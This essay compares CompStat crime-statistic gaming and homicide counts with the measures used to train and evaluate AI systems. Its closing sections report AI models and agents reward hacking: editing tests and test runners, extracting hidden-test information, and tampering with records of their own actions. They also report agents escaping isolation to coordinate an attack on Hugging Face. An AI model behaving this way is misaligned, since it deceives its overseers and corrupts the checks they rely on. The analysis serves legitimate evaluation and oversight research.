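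*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) developed the standard economic model of this problem. An employer wants an employee to divide effort among several tasks but can see only certain performance measures, which depend partly on effort and partly on luck. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. A larger bonus increases effort on the measured task but makes the employee's income depend more on luck. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a larger bonus also draws effort away from tasks the employer can't measure.

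One of their examples is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' scores on basic skills tests, and who may then neglect curiosity and creative thinking. A more extreme example is a building contractor whose client can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes. Suppose the work is worthless without any care, and the contractor finds an hour spent on either task equally tiring. Any bonus for finishing early will then lead the contractor to spend all the time on speed and none on care, so the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. This depends on their assumption that people will do some work without a bonus, and will divide it as the client wants if neither task pays more.

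Patrols are still worth something if nobody does any community work, so the extreme version of the model doesn't apply to police work. But the milder versions still imply that the harder an important task is to measure, the less an employer should reward the tasks that compete with it. CompStat put strong pressure on commanders over seven crime counts, and some of the other work police do is very likely both important and harder to measure.

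In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to falsification. If an employee can manipulate the measure and the manipulation wastes resources, the employer should weaken the bonus until the loss from manipulation balances the gain from genuine work. A police department could therefore reduce false reporting by putting less pressure on commanders (a lower b) as well as by auditing them more often (a higher p).

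*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and risk. Distortion is the extent to which a measure rewards effort in the wrong places, and risk is the extent to which it depends on things the employee doesn't control. Both are separate from how easy the measure is to falsify. An accurate arrest count can still reward the wrong work. A precinct's homicide count is hard to falsify, but New York's precincts averaged only about four murders each in 2025, so chance has a large effect on the count.

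### More minor arrests

CompStat gives police a reason to make more arrests because departments often count those too. Sparrow (2015), in *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization*, lists arrests, citations and street searches among the figures departments use to judge their work, along with reported crime, clearance rates and response times. He notes that response times show police are answering calls quickly and enforcement counts show they are working hard. These figures can't show whether an arrest was a good idea.

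In Eckhouse's model of this pressure, an officer can do nothing, take on long-term work such as a complex investigation, or do "guaranteed" work such as arresting people for carrying drugs. A supervisor who checks on an investigation before it has produced anything can't tell it from idleness and may punish both. If an investigation has a 40% chance of success, the officer pursuing it faces a 60% risk of punishment at each check. An idle officer is certain to be punished, and one who makes easy arrests is safe. More checks therefore discourage idleness most, but they also discourage investigations. Eckhouse counts falsifying records as guaranteed work too, because it improves the figures in time for the next meeting, while any scandal usually comes much later.

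She then examined arrests in 47 large cities between 1990 and 2013, comparing changes in cities that adopted CompStat with changes in cities that had not yet adopted it. Outside New York, adoption was associated with roughly 3,600 more arrests for minor offences per city each year, about 12% of the number in a typical city. With New York included, the average increase was more than 20,000. Minor offences' share of all arrests also rose by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points. The number of serious crimes recorded did not fall.

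This is fairly good evidence that officers do more of what their supervisors count, but weaker evidence that they do less of other work. Outside New York, arrests for serious crimes rose slightly, though the rise could be due to chance, so minor arrests don't seem to have replaced serious ones. Some of the extra arrests may have come from officers who would otherwise have been idle, which is an improvement by CompStat's own standard. Eckhouse had no data on community work or unfinished investigations, where her model predicts the loss.

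The lack of a fall in recorded crime also weakens the argument that CompStat caused widespread falsification. If police had begun hiding many more serious crimes, the recorded number should have dropped even if the true number stayed the same. But the margin of error in her estimate is more than 6,000 crimes per city each year in either direction, so a modest fall could have gone undetected, whether it came from less crime or from falsified records.

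Cities also chose when to adopt CompStat, so a new police chief who wanted more arrests might have introduced it alongside other changes. Eckhouse found no systematic trend in crime before adoption, and argues that most cities introduced CompStat long after they had begun concentrating on minor disorder. Such comparisons can still go wrong if the effects differ between early and late adopters, because some cities that have already adopted CompStat serve as the comparison for later adopters. Concerns about the method's limits led Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2023) to reanalyse 49 studies that used it, in *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*.

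Pasha, a scholar of public management, studied small and medium-sized American cities over 14 years and found that CompStat was associated with some reduction in crime. The reduction varied by type of crime, and crime trends already seemed to be different in the cities that adopted CompStat, so it may not have caused the reduction. He also found that CompStat significantly increased the risk of arrest for Black people, especially juveniles. The two studies differ on crime, but both suggest that CompStat leads to more arrests of some kind.

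More minor arrests might be justified if they reduce serious crime. New York's police made about 200,000 misdemeanour arrests in 2009, and Zimring says they mostly increased minor arrests where they believed this would prevent more serious crime. He found no rigorous evidence of how much these arrests, or the more than half a million street stops in the city that year, had improved public safety.

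Departments may also have trouble judging the harm their policing does because they rarely measure it. *Measuring What Matters* argues that police track reported crime closely but seldom analyse the harms of unnecessary or racially unequal policing with the same care. Departments then count an arrest as work done but don't record that the person lost a job because of it.

When some important work is hard to measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job with strong rewards and the others in a separate job with weaker ones. A police department could judge patrol commanders by weekly figures and exempt the detectives who handle long investigations. It couldn't separate the arrest count from the harm of unnecessary arrests this way, because an officer who makes an unnecessary arrest adds to both at once.

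## What goes wrong if police are judged by homicide alone?

If a city judged commanders by the murder count alone instead of by seven crime counts, it would have a poor guide to how well each commander was doing. The figures would probably be accurate, since homicide is so hard to falsify. But most precincts have too few killings to compare, whether a victim dies depends partly on the weapon and the surgeon, and most of the crime that residents suffer isn't fatal.

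### Too few killings to compare

Suppose a precinct averages five homicides a year and nothing about the area changes. If the killings are independent, meaning one doesn't make another more or less likely, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation is the square root of the average, about 2.2. In roughly half the years, chance alone would produce either three or fewer homicides or seven or more.

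Suppose a new commander really does lower the average from five homicides a year to four. To distinguish this from luck, an analyst could compare the average over n years before the change with the average over n years after it. The difference between those averages has a standard error of √((5 + 4)/n), or 3/√n. A common test requires a difference of at least two standard errors. The real difference of one homicide a year reaches that threshold when n is 36, so the analyst would need 36 years of data on each side. Even then, the result would pass the test only about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it.

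A 20% fall in felony assaults is much easier to detect than the same fall in murders. If assaults drop from 350 to 280, the standard error is √630, or about 25, so the fall of 70 is 2.8 standard errors after a single year. The number of years of data needed both before and after a 20% fall to detect it is 180 divided by the annual count. These counts are realistic for New York, where precincts averaged about four murders and 390 felony assaults in 2025.

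Killings aren't fully independent, since one gang shooting can provoke another and a single attack can kill several people. Florence, Shepherd and colleagues found in *Effectiveness of anonymised information sharing and use* that monthly counts of assaults and of hospital admissions for violence in British cities varied more than the Poisson formula implies. If the variance of homicides were twice their average, the analyst would need 72 years of data on each side instead of 36. The same correction would raise the time needed for assaults from six months to about a year.

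Even New York's citywide totals can be hard to interpret. The table applies the same test to murder counts from a monthly NYPD release (2026), El Diario NY, and ABC7 New York's *NYPD touts 'historic' decline in murders, shootings across New York City*.

| Murders | Earlier count | Later count | Change | Size in standard errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| City, 2024 to 2025 | 382 | 305 | −20% | 2.9 |
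| City, January 2025 to January 2026 | 30 | 12 | −60% | 2.8 |
| City, January–October 2025 to 2026 | 273 | 230 | −16% | 1.9 |
| Brooklyn, January–October 2025 to 2026 | 83 | 61 | −27% | 1.8 |

Murders in both the city and Brooklyn hit record lows for the first ten months of 2026, though neither fall quite reaches two standard errors. Murder probably became less common, but a ranking of individual precincts by murder count would mostly reflect chance. The January change does reach two standard errors, but with so many months and precincts to choose from, someone looking for a striking change could find one by chance.

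Assaults are common enough that the count can quickly show an improvement, whether real or false. A commander who kept 70 assaults out of the count over a year, or one or two a week, would produce the same convincing fall from 350 to 280.

### Surgeons and guns

If a robber stabs a man, the crime is a homicide if he dies and an assault if a surgeon saves him. *Murder and Medicine* (Harris, Thomas and colleagues, 2002) argued that American trauma care had turned many would-be homicides into assaults. It used police figures from 1960 to 1999 to calculate lethality, the number of homicides divided by the total of homicides and aggravated assaults. In 1960 police recorded 9,110 homicides and 154,320 aggravated assaults, so 5.6% of these attacks were fatal. In 1999 they recorded 15,522 homicides and 911,740 aggravated assaults, and lethality had fallen to 1.7%.

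The researchers then looked at changes in weapons, and used nationwide county data to compare lethality with the presence of doctors, hospitals and trauma centres. They credited trauma care with most of the decline in lethality and found that the other explanations they examined had at best a modest influence. According to California Healthline's *Medical Improvements in Trauma Care Lead to Reduction in Homicide Rate*, the death rate fell by 2.5% a year for gun and knife attacks and by 3.5% to 4% for other attacks. If attacks in 1999 had been as deadly as in 1960, there would have been about 52,000 homicides that year, more than three times the actual number.

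If better surgery reduced the share of attacks that kill the victim by 2.5% a year, homicides would fall by 22% over ten years even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Police judged by homicide alone would get credit for that fall.

But the estimate depends on how many assaults police choose to record as aggravated. Eckberg (2014), in *Trends in Conflict*, argued that police had come to record many incidents they would once have ignored or treated as minor. Emergency call centres, computerised records and laws requiring arrests for domestic assault could all have had this effect. He cited an estimate that the share of reported assaults police recorded almost doubled between 1973 and 1988. If the extra cases were mostly minor, lethality would appear to fall even if seriously injured people were as likely to die as before.

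Eckberg therefore replaced recorded assaults with serious injuries from the national victim survey, such as gunshot and stab wounds, broken bones and injuries that put someone in hospital for at least two days. The survey doesn't interview children under 12, so he left them out of the homicide count too. On this measure, there were 59 deaths per 1,000 serious cases in both 1973 and 1999. The measure based on police records fell by 62% over the same years.

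One of the two series must be badly wrong about the trend, unless each is slightly wrong in opposite directions. Changes in police recording are a more likely explanation for most of the difference than problems with the survey. If the survey hid a fall as large as the one in police records, the share of serious injuries it detected must have shrunk by almost 4% a year. Participation did decline from the mid-1990s, which might have had some such effect. But in 1993, 96% of the households contacted still took part, about the same share as in the 1970s. By then lethality had already fallen by 53% in the police figures but by only 12% in the survey, a change small enough to be due to chance.

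A Canadian study supports the same conclusion. Andresen's *Homicide and medical science* found the American pattern in Canadian data, but according to Eckberg, the decline after 1980 disappeared when Andresen used narrower measures of serious assault, such as attempted homicide.

Eckberg's survey data begin in 1973, so he can't use them to test the earlier part of the decline, and he doesn't claim to have settled the matter. He also doesn't deny that medicine saves lives, and studies he reviews commonly find that major trauma centres reduce deaths among the injured by 15% to 20%. But in the early 1990s, 58% of Americans killed with guns died before receiving any medical care.

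He also thinks deadlier weapons offset some of the medical progress. Between 2001 and 2010, about 202 of every 1,000 people shot in an assault died, compared with 17 of every 1,000 stabbed. If attackers stabbed 1,000 people one year, then shot 100 and stabbed 900 the next, deaths would rise from about 17 to 35. Police can fairly claim credit for getting guns off the street, but a fall in homicide achieved this way doesn't mean fewer people were attacked.

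Harris and colleagues divided a good count of homicides by a count of recorded assaults, which was much easier to change. Any ratio of killings to recorded assaults has the same weakness, including New York's number of assaults per murder, which has risen recently.

### What a homicide count leaves out

Murders made up 230 of the 96,059 index crimes New York recorded in the first ten months of 2026, or about one in 420. A homicide count could still represent the other crimes if they all rose and fell together, as they sometimes do. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Trends in the Lethality of Crime* found that between 1994 and 1999 the national rates of homicide and robbery each fell by 37%, and the rate of assault fell by 41%.

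The ratio of homicides to other violent crimes can also change quickly. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Less Frequent, More Deadly* (2025) found that homicides per 1,000 aggravated assaults and robberies rose by 31% between 2019 and 2020 in 17 large cities. Trauma care can hardly have deteriorated that much in a year. More attackers may have used guns, or fewer victims may have reported assaults and robberies during the pandemic. Berg argues in *Trends in the Lethality of American Violence* that the number of violent disputes in a society and the share that turn deadly can change independently.

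New York had a similar split in 2023. Homicides fell by 12% and shootings by 25%, but major crime overall hardly changed and stayed a third above its 2019 level. This fits Chalfin's view that a few people are responsible for most lethal violence. Vital City's *A Safer City and Nation, With Asterisks* suggests that they may number only a few thousand in a city of nearly nine million. El Diario NY reported that major crime on public transport rose by 3.9% in the first eleven months of 2026, while murders across the city were at a record low.

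Judging police only on homicide also hides the harm their methods can do. In New York's mass street stops, for example, a stop that found nothing could still frighten or humiliate the person stopped, but this didn't show up in the homicide count. Chance can also make such methods look effective. If murders in a precinct happened to fall from six to three after a wave of stops, its commander would naturally credit the stops.

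The same problem arises in a current dispute over the New York police department's gang database, which Mayor Zohran Mamdani promised during his campaign to abolish. The department attributes its record lows in murders and shootings partly to operations against gangs, and CBS News' *NYPD celebrates fewest murders, shootings, shooting victims in recorded history through October* reported that experts think this could make the promise harder to keep. According to Chalfin's summary of the debate, critics consider such databases discriminatory and too broad, while defenders reply that gun violence is concentrated among few people and that officers without a database would rely more on subjective judgement. The fall in murders may well support the defenders' claim that the database works, but it doesn't measure how many people are wrongly included.

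### Adding shootings

Counting everyone who is shot, whether or not they die, would remove some of the effect of luck on the figures and most of the effect of surgeons. Police also seem to learn about most shootings. In an Atlanta study cited by Florence and colleagues, 13% of shootings treated in hospital emergency departments were missing from police records. By comparison, British and Scandinavian studies found that police had no record of two thirds to three quarters of all violent incidents treated in emergency departments.

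Shootings outnumber murders, but not by much. ASIS International reports 688 shooting incidents in New York in 2025, or about nine per precinct. At that rate, to detect a 20% fall in one precinct, an analyst would still need 20 years of data from before the fall and 20 years from after it.

Shooting counts are more useful for larger areas. Brooklyn had 190 shootings in the first eleven months of 2026. At that rate, a 20% fall could be detected in a little under a year, compared with about two and a half years for the borough's murders. A city could reasonably judge a borough commander partly on shootings. But adding shootings would not fix the narrowness of a homicide count, because they leave out beatings, stabbings and theft, and in 2023 they fell even faster than murders while other crime stayed high.

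### Asking victims

Victim surveys cover crimes that nobody reported, and precinct commanders can't edit the answers. But the surveys need very large samples to measure serious violence. The 2010 national survey included interviews with about 73,000 people. It produced an estimate that 203,000 people across the country had suffered serious injuries from crime, with a standard error of 13%. Even nationally, a 20% fall from one year to the next would have been only about one standard error of the change.

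A survey of one precinct would not work for this purpose. If 1% of residents suffered a serious assault each year, detecting a fall to 0.8% would require interviewing about 18,000 people a year, or roughly one resident in six. Surveys also miss many of the people most at risk. Eckberg cites a finding that 39% of Black males aged 12 to 19 in the national sample did not respond in 2005.

Surveys work better for common experiences, such as theft or feeling unsafe, and for comparisons over several years. In an essay that Chalfin summarises, Gloria Gong proposes a "Felt Safety Index" for New York that would use anonymous data on foot traffic and park use instead of interviews. The index might capture something residents care about that crime counts leave out, but more people working from home would also reduce foot traffic. The city would have to test the index before holding anyone accountable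 for its results.

### Hospital records in Cardiff

Hospitals see many victims whom police never hear about. In Cardiff, Wales, emergency department receptionists began asking patients injured in violence exactly where and when they were attacked and what weapon was used. Hospital staff removed identifying details and sent the data every month to an analyst, who combined them with police information to map where violence was concentrated.

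A group of police, city officials and doctors met about every six weeks to decide how to act on the results. They changed patrol routes, moved officers from the suburbs to the city centre at weekends, and targeted bars and clubs where violence was common. The city also closed part of a street lined with bars to traffic, ran more late-night public transport and made some bars use plastic glasses. The full programme, now known as the Cardiff model, began in January 2003.

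Florence and colleagues compared Cardiff with 14 cities that the British government considered similar, three of which had usable hospital admission records. The table shows average monthly rates per 100,000 people before and after the programme began.

| | Cardiff | Comparison cities |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hospital admissions for violence | 6.7 → 5.4 | 5.3 → 8.4 |
| Woundings recorded by police | 54 → 82 | 54 → 114 |
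| Minor assaults recorded by police | 15 → 20 | 42 → 33 |

Hospital admissions were an estimated 42% lower than they would have been without the programme, after adjusting for unemployment, police numbers and other factors. But the woundings recorded by police in Cardiff rose by about half, partly because a new national standard made police record more violence, and recorded minor assaults rose by 28%. A chief who compared recorded violence year on year, as CompStat does, would have criticised Cardiff's commanders even though fewer people were going into hospital.

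This is good evidence that sharing the data helped, but it comes from one city that chose to take part. Only three cities had comparable admissions data, and Cardiff started with a higher rate than those cities, so some of its improvement may have been a return to normal. The programme also combined many changes, and late buses might have prevented some fights without any hospital data. Shepherd belonged to the Cardiff research group that developed the model. A separate analysis by Florence, Shepherd and colleagues estimated that the model saved £6.9 million in 2007, but that figure relies on woundings recorded by police.

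Others have since adopted the idea. Since 2022, health services in England and Wales have had a legal duty to share data on violent injuries, according to *Self-harm and Violence Presenting to Emergency Care Registry (SAVER) project*. In West Allis, a suburb of Milwaukee, only hospital data identified a school where many children were being violently injured. Cardiff University's *How the ‘Cardiff Model’ is tackling US violence* (2020) reports this case and cites a study that found police in Georgia did not know about almost 90% of the violence that emergency hospitals treated. The university has an interest in promoting its own model, but many studies have found that police miss a great deal of violence.

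Hospital admissions might also be a fair measure for judging police, because a precinct can't edit them and they are more common than homicides. At Cardiff's earlier rate, a New York precinct of average size would have about 90 admissions a year, enough to detect a 20% fall in two years. But hospitals can also change how they record injuries. Emergency attendances are far more numerous than admissions, but Florence and colleagues couldn't use them because the comparison cities' data weren't good enough.

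### Planning without judging

A police department needs crime reports, even if they are easy to falsify, to know where burglaries are happening. It could use the reports to direct patrols but stop using the totals to decide which commanders to promote or remove, so commanders would gain little by hiding burglaries.

Cardiff shows that police can plan with shared data, but it doesn't test what happens when crime reports are used only for planning. The British government used the same groups of similar cities to manage police performance, so Cardiff's officers still had reason to worry about their recorded total. Nobody seems to have compared departments that judge commanders on their crime reports with otherwise similar departments that use the reports only for planning.

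It might not work. A chief who sees a map covered in burglaries will judge the local commander by it, even if burglary doesn't officially count toward promotion. A commander who knows that burglary doesn't count may also neglect it. Having people with no say in promotions run the planning meeting would help with the first problem but probably not the second.

A department could reduce both problems by judging precinct commanders on things they control, such as whether their reports pass an outside audit, whether officers went where the crime map showed trouble, and what the commanders did when a plan failed. It could judge borough commanders on shootings and hospital admissions over several years. The chief would no longer have a weekly measure of each precinct's performance, but one based on homicide would have mostly reflected luck.

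## What does this imply for the measures on which AI systems are trained and judged?

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their behaviour and adjusting them to make high-scoring behaviour more common. They also use scores to compare systems and to decide whether one is safe to release. Like a precinct's crime total, such a score is a proxy. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, contrasted the easy goal of reducing reported crimes with the hard goal of actually preventing crime.

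### Christiano's argument

The argument has six steps:

1. Some goals are easy to measure over a short time and others aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and see which ones work. Trial and error is much less use for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was good.
2. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful by searching through huge numbers of strategies. It therefore advances easily measured goals faster than other goals.
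3. People will try to use this power for the hard goals too, by building proxies for them.
4. Under enough optimisation, the proxies come apart from the goals. Christiano's police force reduces complaints and raises people's reported sense of security, but eventually does so by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures.
5. For a while, people can notice these problems, improve the proxies and ban particular abuses. Later the system becomes too complex for people to repair by reasoning alone. The repairs then need trial and error as well, aimed at another easily measured target.
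6. Human intentions gradually lose their influence over where society is going, perhaps without any moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

CompStat fits the third and fourth steps well, including the officers who talked victims out of filing complaints. The last two steps are forecasts about much more capable systems, and crime figures can't test them directly.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, presented CompStat as a case of this kind. He wrote that New York's reported crime was down 80% in one year while officers put the real fall at about 40%, and that the system may have made cities less safe. His source was a podcast, and the first claim doesn't match the records, which show that the 80% fall took 19 years. Outside records also suggest that most of the fall was real. CompStat is therefore a good example of officials corrupting a proxy, but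 not of a proxy that stopped tracking the outcome.

### Does the homicide record count against it?

Commanders faced questions about murders, robberies and thefts at the same meetings. Yet New York's police count of murders stayed close to the health department's count of homicides. If pressure alone were enough to make any proxy diverge from the outcome it stands for, the murder count should have diverged too.

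The murder count may have stayed more accurate because it was under weaker pressure. Murders make up little of the weekly total, so a commander could gain more by hiding thefts, and at less risk. The surveys of retired officers asked about pressure over index crime as a whole, so they can't show whether the pressure over murder was weaker. But Chicago's superintendent reportedly did care about the murder total, and the disputed deaths there came to 2% or 3% of it, so stronger pressure seems to have distorted that count only slightly.

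Another reply is that police don't write death certificates. This is true, but it means that a measure's accuracy depends on who keeps the record as well as on the amount of pressure. An AI developer can sometimes choose who keeps the record.

Christiano's argument concerns goals that are hard to measure. Deaths are easy to count, and fewer killings is very close to what residents want, so he has no reason to expect the homicide count to fail quickly as a measure. It does sometimes fail as a proxy for the harder goal of preventing crime in general. In New York in 2026, for example, murders fell but felony assaults didn't.

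The homicide record refutes the claim that every measure under pressure will drift, but that claim is stronger than the one Christiano made. The record supports the first half of his fifth step, since an outside record kept one measure fairly accurate for decades. It gives little reason to think this would last against a system that keeps getting better at finding weaknesses, because New York's commanders were probably no better at deceiving a medical examiner in 2009 than in 1994.

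### Four questions for an AI measure

The conditions that kept homicide counts accurate suggest four questions about any AI measure: who records the result, whether the AI system can influence whoever records it, whether the categories are clear, and whether somebody can check individual cases.

The table gives rough answers for four common measures. Visible tests are small programs that check an AI system's code, and the system can read them while it works. Hidden tests also check the code, but the system isn't supposed to see them.

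| | Approval ratings | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Real-world results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who records it | Users or paid raters | The developer's software | The developer's or an outside tester's software | Customers, hospitals, courts |
| Can the system reach the recorder? | Yes, through its answers | Often | Sometimes | Less often |
| Are the categories clear? | No | Passing is clear, cheating isn't | Passing is clear, cheating isn't | Sometimes |
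| Can someone check cases singly? | Only a sample | Only a sample | Only a sample | Often, but late |

None of the four has everything that homicide has. The answers also depend on how a developer sets up the measure.

### Approval ratings

An AI system can influence the person who rates it just by answering them. If its answer sounds convincing, that person may approve work that is wrong. Police could similarly influence reported crime figures when they spoke to a victim before anyone had written a report.

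*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from the team behind the Qwen language models on how to score AI systems that write software, is more favourable to users as judges. It argues that users are the most faithful judges because they know what they wanted, and relatively robust ones because they judge whether the result is useful. When the team trained a system on signals from users' reactions, the system's scores rose on five internal tests, by 13.3 percentage points on one.

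Those gains show that users' reactions contain useful information, but not how accurate the ratings would remain if developers optimised for them much harder. A user who can't read code can only judge whether a program seems to work, and a hidden fault may not appear for months.

Expert reviewers would catch more faults, but the Qwen team accepts that developers can't get enough expert reviews for training, so developers often use another AI model as the judge. When such a judge only read the code for a web page, systems could exploit it through the length of their output. A judge that opened the page in a browser and tried to use it was harder to exploit. Testing the page this way is like an auditor phoning the victim of a crime instead of only re-reading the police report.

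### Tests the system can see

Reward hacking is scoring well on a training or test measure without doing the task the measure stands for. In programming, it can mean writing code that works only for the examples in the tests, or changing the tests.

*The Verification Horizon* measured how often this sort of behaviour occurred, using an automated review of the commands, edits and searches that one model, Qwen-Turbo, made while attempting programming tasks. The model passed 60% of its attempts overall. The table shows four of the behaviours the researchers looked for.

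| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate when it occurred |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Only the last of these was associated with an above-average pass rate. The developers had already closed some of the easier loopholes, which may be why tampering seldom helped. But the model may also have tampered mainly when it was stuck, on tasks it would otherwise have failed even more often. The pass rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

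The team then filtered out badly designed tasks and added a monitor that tracked how the model reached its answer. On three versions of a standard programming test, the rate of solutions obtained by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate of clean solutions rose by half, from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of the same set of tasks, the overall pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, and a manager who saw only that rate would have concluded that the model had got worse.

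The 0.56% presumably includes only the hacks the researchers could recognise. They were reporting on their own model, just as New York's police department reported its own error rates.

### Tests the system can't see

Hidden tests should catch code that works only on the visible examples. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test designed to detect reward hacking, treats solutions that pass every test as probably correct, those that fail a visible test as probably honest failures, and those that pass all the visible tests but fail a hidden one as possible hacks.

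This sorting misses some hacks because AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, often combine a hack with a real method and so pass many of the hidden tests. It can also misclassify an honest solution that fails a hidden test because it overlooks an unusual case. *EvilGenie* therefore adds five AI judges and a check for edited test files, and a person makes the final decision on anything flagged.

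*Countdown-Code* (2026) also treats a failed hidden test as insufficient proof of cheating. In its programming experiment, the system could see up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. The researchers measured hacking as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests, because a model too weak to pass any of them would otherwise look honest. If 10 of 100 solutions pass the visible tests and five of those are hacks, the rate is 50% by this method and 5% as a share of all solutions. Error rates in audits of crime reports also depend on the denominator.

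Researchers can also plant a weakness deliberately, so that they know exactly when a system has used it. A police auditor could similarly report a staged robbery to see what the officer writes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted weaknesses in text games. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and remembered the earlier games. The researchers hid the answer where the models could find it.

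The models often played several games before they found the answer, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. The paper calls hacking "addictive", which seems too strong, because a model that remembers a reliable way to win will naturally reuse it, and models that hack once may have been more likely to hack from the start. A short test can miss hacking that appears later.

### One model, three scores

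METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, ran into a problem much like a dispute over crime categories. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its tests are over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

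METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Cheating meant exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task didn't allow. For instance, the model had used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

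| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three describe the same model. Counting the tasks on which the model cheated as failures may make it look too weak, because it may have been able to solve some of them honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Dropping them left no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measure.

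The choice of category mattered far more in METR's results than in New York's police audits, where the 2013 committee's corrections changed the yearly trend by less than one percentage point. But METR published all three results, so readers can see how much depends on the rule, while CompStat's weekly sheet gives one figure for each crime.

METR wasn't a fully independent recorder either. A medical examiner doesn't need the police commissioner's approval to certify a homicide, but OpenAI supplied METR's access to the model and had to approve the post before publication. METR says it understood this as a check for confidential information and didn't change its conclusions because of the review. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

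### When the test itself is broken

Some scores are wrong even when nobody cheats. SWE-Bench Pro measures whether AI models can make changes to real software projects, and checks their work with tests written for the original changes. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had increasingly been exposed to the older test's material. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July.

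OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review judged 249 to be broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details the instructions never mentioned. Other tasks had incomplete or misleading instructions, or tests so weak that unfinished work could pass.

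The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, a model passes about 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests were the main fault in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, at least 36 of its passes were on tasks with some other main fault.

A model could have passed some of those by guessing what the test required or by finding an existing solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

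Broken tasks do more damage when they are used to train AI systems than when they are used to rank them. If a test rejects every honest solution, the system can earn the reward only by cheating. A police commander is in a similar position when superiors demand a drop in reported crime in a year when crime rose. *The Verification Horizon* found that badly designed tasks were much more common among those a model never solved, so a developer who mistakes them for hard problems may be training the system to cheat.

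Researchers can study this pressure in AI systems through experiments that nobody could run on police precincts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents 20 programming problems in three versions, with sound tests, one faulty test or two contradictory tests. One group of agents saw only the problem. The other three groups also saw a working cheat, presented as an anonymous snippet, a teammate's accepted answer, or an accepted answer with a higher score. Each of the four groups had 180 agents. This design can separate the effect of an impossible demand from the effect of seeing a colleague rewarded for cheating, which a New York commander at a CompStat meeting may have experienced together.

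The audit of SWE-Bench Pro also gives some reason for optimism about Christiano's fifth step. OpenAI notes that better models make flawed tests easier to find, so the ability to check may improve along with the ability to cheat. But the engineers still found more broken tasks than the AI-assisted review did, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation only about five months after making it. The Qwen team concludes that no fixed scoring method can last as models improve, and that developers must keep rebuilding their methods.

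### When the system can reach its scorer

The comparison with homicide counts is weakest on the second of the four questions. New York's commanders could change a police file but not the medical examiner's, whereas a capable AI agent may be able to change the software that scores it or feed that software false information.

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well agents could exploit software flaws, some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake.

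The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records the investigators examined.

This makes it hard to draw a simple lesson from the police figures. In the earlier model of falsification, a commander takes the chance of detection as given and hides less when it rises. An agent that can tamper with the scorer may instead try to lower that chance. These agents seem to have attacked the check because they believed it was stricter. They were taking a test of hacking ability, so they aren't typical of AI systems, but an outside recorder protects a measure only if the system being measured can't reach the recorder.

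Clarke argued that people who tamper with a measure tend to get caught, as happened with CompStat, but that AI systems might be harder to catch because they are hard to interpret. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied in a comment that AI systems are easier to inspect than people, although a single system that replaced a whole institution might be harder to inspect than the institution was.

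The evidence since then partly supports Shah. Investigators could read the step-by-step records of more than a thousand agents, while nobody had transcripts of most conversations between commanders and sergeants. But detailed records help only if the agents can't rewrite them. The investigators also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

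### Gaming without intent

A sergeant who leaves a knife out of a robbery report usually knows he is misreporting the crime, but an AI system can learn to game a measure without intending to. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so if a system finds a shortcut that scores well, it will use that shortcut more often.

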